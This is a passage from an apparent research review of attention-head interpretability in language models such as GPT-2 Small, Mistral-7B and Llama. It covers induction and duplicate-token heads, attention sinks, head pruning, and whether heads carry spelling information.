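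Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two induction heads in GPT-2 Small, 5.1 and 5.5. They gave the model random tokens containing a repeated sequence and measured how much attention each head put on the token that should come next. Head 5.5 put about 0.7 there when only one token had repeated. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there, but more than 0.7 once two or more tokens in a row had repeated. The researchers then altered real examples of long repeats so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

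The tokens in the first test were random, so the heads had to match them by identity, and spelling gave no clue about what came next. An induction head can still finish a split word. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that predicts "board" when the current token came before "board" earlier in the text. If "blackboard" has already appeared, a second "black" activates the feature. The model can copy "board" this way without moving any information about its letters.

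### Duplicate-token heads

A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier copy of the current token, not to the token after that copy. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 put 45% to 48% of their attention on the first copy of a repeated word. When the word hadn't appeared before, they put less than 1% on a randomly chosen earlier position.

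When a synonym such as "physician" replaced the second "doctor", head 0.5 attended to "doctor" only 1% as strongly, but head 1.11 attended 29% as strongly. Balogh also found that these false matches became rarer as the two words' embeddings became less similar. Embeddings contain information about both meaning and spelling, so this doesn't show which one the heads respond to. Comparing "doctor" with both "physician" and "proctor" would help separate the effects of meaning and spelling.

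The label given to a fourth head, 3.0, depended on the test. Kissane and colleagues had labelled it a duplicate-token head, and it put 28% of its attention on the first copy of a repeated word. But in a control with new tokens, it always put more than 10% of its attention on the preceding text, as unrelated heads did, so Balogh relabelled it as a head that attends to earlier text in general. That control may be too strict. A head has to attend to something even when nothing repeats, so a genuine duplicate-token head that falls back on an early token could fail it.

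Kissane and colleagues also studied what such heads send in the task where GPT-2 names the person who receives the drink. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from a prompt that had other names and extra filler text but kept its repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. Using a prompt that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The result depended mostly on where the name stood relative to "and" and little on which name it was, so the name's letters can't have mattered much either.

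### Heads that respond to grammar

A syntactic head would link words by their grammatical relation, for example by attending from a verb to its subject. There is less evidence for such heads. Kissane and colleagues associate head 8.5 of GPT-2 Small with paired constructions such as "either A or B" and "neither C nor D", and head 8.1 with copying prepositions. A person assigned both labels by interpreting the ten features most closely tied to each head.

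Ferrando and Voita grouped tokens in Llama 2-7B by how much each head and MLP contributed, and found that function words such as articles and prepositions clustered by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words were mostly mixed together. This suggests that how active the heads and MLPs are depends partly on a word's grammatical class, but it doesn't show that any head follows a grammatical relation between two words.

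### Heads that copy an answer

In multiple-choice questions, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku reads from the correct option and copies its label. Luger and colleagues found that the head's query responds to a feature that is active when the model is about to answer such a question, while its key responds to a feature for the correct answer. The label may be a letter such as "B", but that letter is its own token and is unrelated to the spelling of any word.

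The examples that activated this head most strongly in ordinary text included dialogues and a sentiment-classification task, but no multiple-choice questions. In these examples, the head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Different features were active in each case, but the head's key weights mapped several kinds of "relevant" feature close together. This suggests that the head has one general function, though Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples and aren't certain.

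### Attention sinks and resting heads

Many heads attend to an attention sink, usually the start-of-text token, when the context has no information relevant to their function. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3 405B goes to this token. The paper also shows that a head can attend to the sink at some positions and still perform its function at others. Many of the heads it traced for an arithmetic task attended to the start token, mostly at positions that didn't matter for the answer.

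Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, with a peak of 84% in layer 2. Most heads put almost all their attention on sinks only some of the time. The median head put at least 90% of its attention there for only 3.8% of tokens, and a quarter of the heads did so for more than 22.6%.

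Attending to a sink also seems to keep irrelevant information out of the residual stream. In the two layers Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink attention over the last 64 tokens harmed the model more than setting the head's output to zero.

Oskin defines a sink broadly, including the first 64 positions of each 2,048-token passage, every newline, and any token that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention. The character-counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to the last newline by default. If Mistral has similar heads, this census would classify them as idle during much of their work.

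### How many heads a model can lose

Voita et al. (2019) and Michel et al. (2019) permanently removed attention heads from transformers with little loss of performance. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang et al. (2025) instead chose which heads to remove for each input. In 14 Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, they set the outputs of heads that looked inactive to zero and checked whether average accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

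They compared 12 ways of identifying inactive heads. One was to measure average attention to the first token. The measure that worked best for most models was the average length of a head's output vector, divided by the average for its layer. The table gives the share of heads they could remove, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
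|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 10.0% | 21.4% |

On MMLU, the figures in the last column ranged from 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% for a version of OLMo 2. The researchers chose the best measure separately for each model, so some of the advantage over the first-token measure may come from choosing among eleven alternatives.

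The heads that can be removed without loss may differ from question to question, so these percentages don't measure how many heads could be deleted permanently. Suppose a model has ten heads, and each is inactive on a different tenth of the questions. Researchers could remove the inactive head for each question, or 10% of the heads, without any loss, but deleting one head permanently could damage the answers to the nine tenths of questions on which it is active.

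The effect of removing a head can also depend on the benchmark. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a head from Llama 2-7B made no difference on Wikipedia text but did on computer code. A head that is active only when the model spells a word could be inactive on most MMLU questions, and removing it would then leave the score unchanged.

A different criterion makes nearly all heads look unimportant. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) scored the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for eight functions, which include retrieval, syntax and logical reasoning but not spelling or pronunciation. Fewer than 7% scored above 0.001. However, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues managed to remove only 11% of the same model's heads on MMLU, so many of the low-scoring heads probably make small contributions that add up, or help with something the eight functions don't cover.

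### Labelling every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues tried to describe all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention output before the output matrix, where the outputs of the 12 heads stand side by side in one long vector. Each feature's direction $d_i$ therefore divides into 12 slices, one per head. They estimated head $k$'s share of the feature from the length of its slice:

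$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each head, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares:

| Relation between the ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 (9.7%) |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 (5.5%) |
| Two clear groups | 4 (2.7%) |
| Several unrelated groups | 118 (81.9%) |

Researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads they examined do at least two jobs. An ablation confirmed this for head 10.2, which copies digits from earlier in the text and helps complete web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on test sets for both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

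The 90% depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of the text, but the annotator counted it as having several jobs because the topics were unrelated. Under a broader definition, it would have one. The 90% could also be too low, because ten features are a small sample and a head whose features all look related may have further jobs. The method also selects features that depend mostly on one head, so it can miss jobs that several heads share.

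Even so, the review incidentally found one letter-related role. It describes head 10.10, one of the eight acronym heads, as completing capital letters. The review's list of notable heads omits head 8.11, which has the largest single effect on acronyms.

### How the text and the categories shape a census

Oskin categorized each head's attention by where it landed. Excluding attention sinks, about half went to the current token or the 64 before it. Content words further back received 18%, and function words further back received 17%. Only 3.4% went to the tokens an induction head would read.

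The number of specialised heads depended on how Oskin grouped the categories. With 12 categories, only one of the 1,024 heads was nearly pure, and the median head put 23% of its non-sink attention on its largest category. After Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads were nearly pure, all of them reading from nearby tokens.

The census didn't record whether two tokens belong to the same word, so it didn't separate heads that join word pieces from heads that read from any nearby token. It also didn't record what a head copies, so it didn't separate heads that copy a word's first letter from heads that copy its meaning. The four novels probably also contain few acronyms or spelled-out words.

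Different texts can also make different heads look inactive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set their first-token measure to flag 15% of the heads in an OLMo 2 model. On MMLU, the flagged heads were concentrated in later layers and included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, many were in early layers, including more than half of the heads in layer 3.

The cut-off needed to flag 15% of heads as inactive also varied by benchmark, from 7.7% of attention on the first token for MMLU to 26.5% for PIQA. A head could therefore count as inactive on MMLU while giving more than 90% of its attention to other tokens. The cut-off for output length was much more stable, but on MMLU it was about 46% of the layer average, so a head could count as inactive with an output nearly half as long as average.

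Elhelo and Geva infer what heads do from their weights, so they don't need to choose a text. Their method can start from a chosen relation, such as a word and its first letter, or from a head whose main functions are unknown. But their count depends on a list of relations and a minimum score. A head with a low first-letter score could also still read the letter from a later layer's residual stream, where an MLP may have changed how the letter is represented.

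### Three claims about a head

The claim that a head does not route sub-token information can mean that the head has no effect on a sub-token task, that it has a small effect shared with many other heads, or that nobody has tested it on such a task. Most of the evidence about other kinds of head supports the claim only in the third sense.

| Evidence | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| The head looks like an induction, duplicate-token or syntactic head | Not tested, because it may have other jobs |
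| The head rests on a sink in ordinary text | Not tested, because it may be active when the model spells |
| Removing the head leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged | Not tested, because MMLU isn't a spelling test |
| Patching the head alone on a letter task has almost no effect | No effect or a small shared one |
| Removing a group damages a letter task, but removing any one member does little | A shared effect |
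| Removing the head, alone and with others, leaves performance on a letter task intact | No detectable effect on that task |

A head that contributes to the prediction can also have a patching score near zero if it does the same thing in both prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Ferrando and Voita found heads that contributed to nearly every prediction, both in the drink task and in the contrasting prompts. Comparing the two sets of prompts removed these heads from the results.

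In the letter-counting experiment, many heads each restored a few percent of the answer, which is consistent with a small effect shared across heads. The result doesn't establish that the effect is shared, because the researchers didn't test the heads in groups and the models could barely count letters.

The acronym experiment comes closer to showing that most heads are unnecessary for a letter task, since only the eight acronym heads had to carry information about the specific words in the prompt. Some of the other 136 heads might still carry the same letters as those eight, or matter for initials inside longer tokens.

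It takes a large test to distinguish a head that has no effect on spelling from one that has a small effect. Suppose removing a certain head makes a model misspell one word in 200. On a test of 100 words, removing it would change no answers about 60% of the time. If 40 such heads each affected different words, removing all of them would lower the model's spelling accuracy by 20 percentage points.
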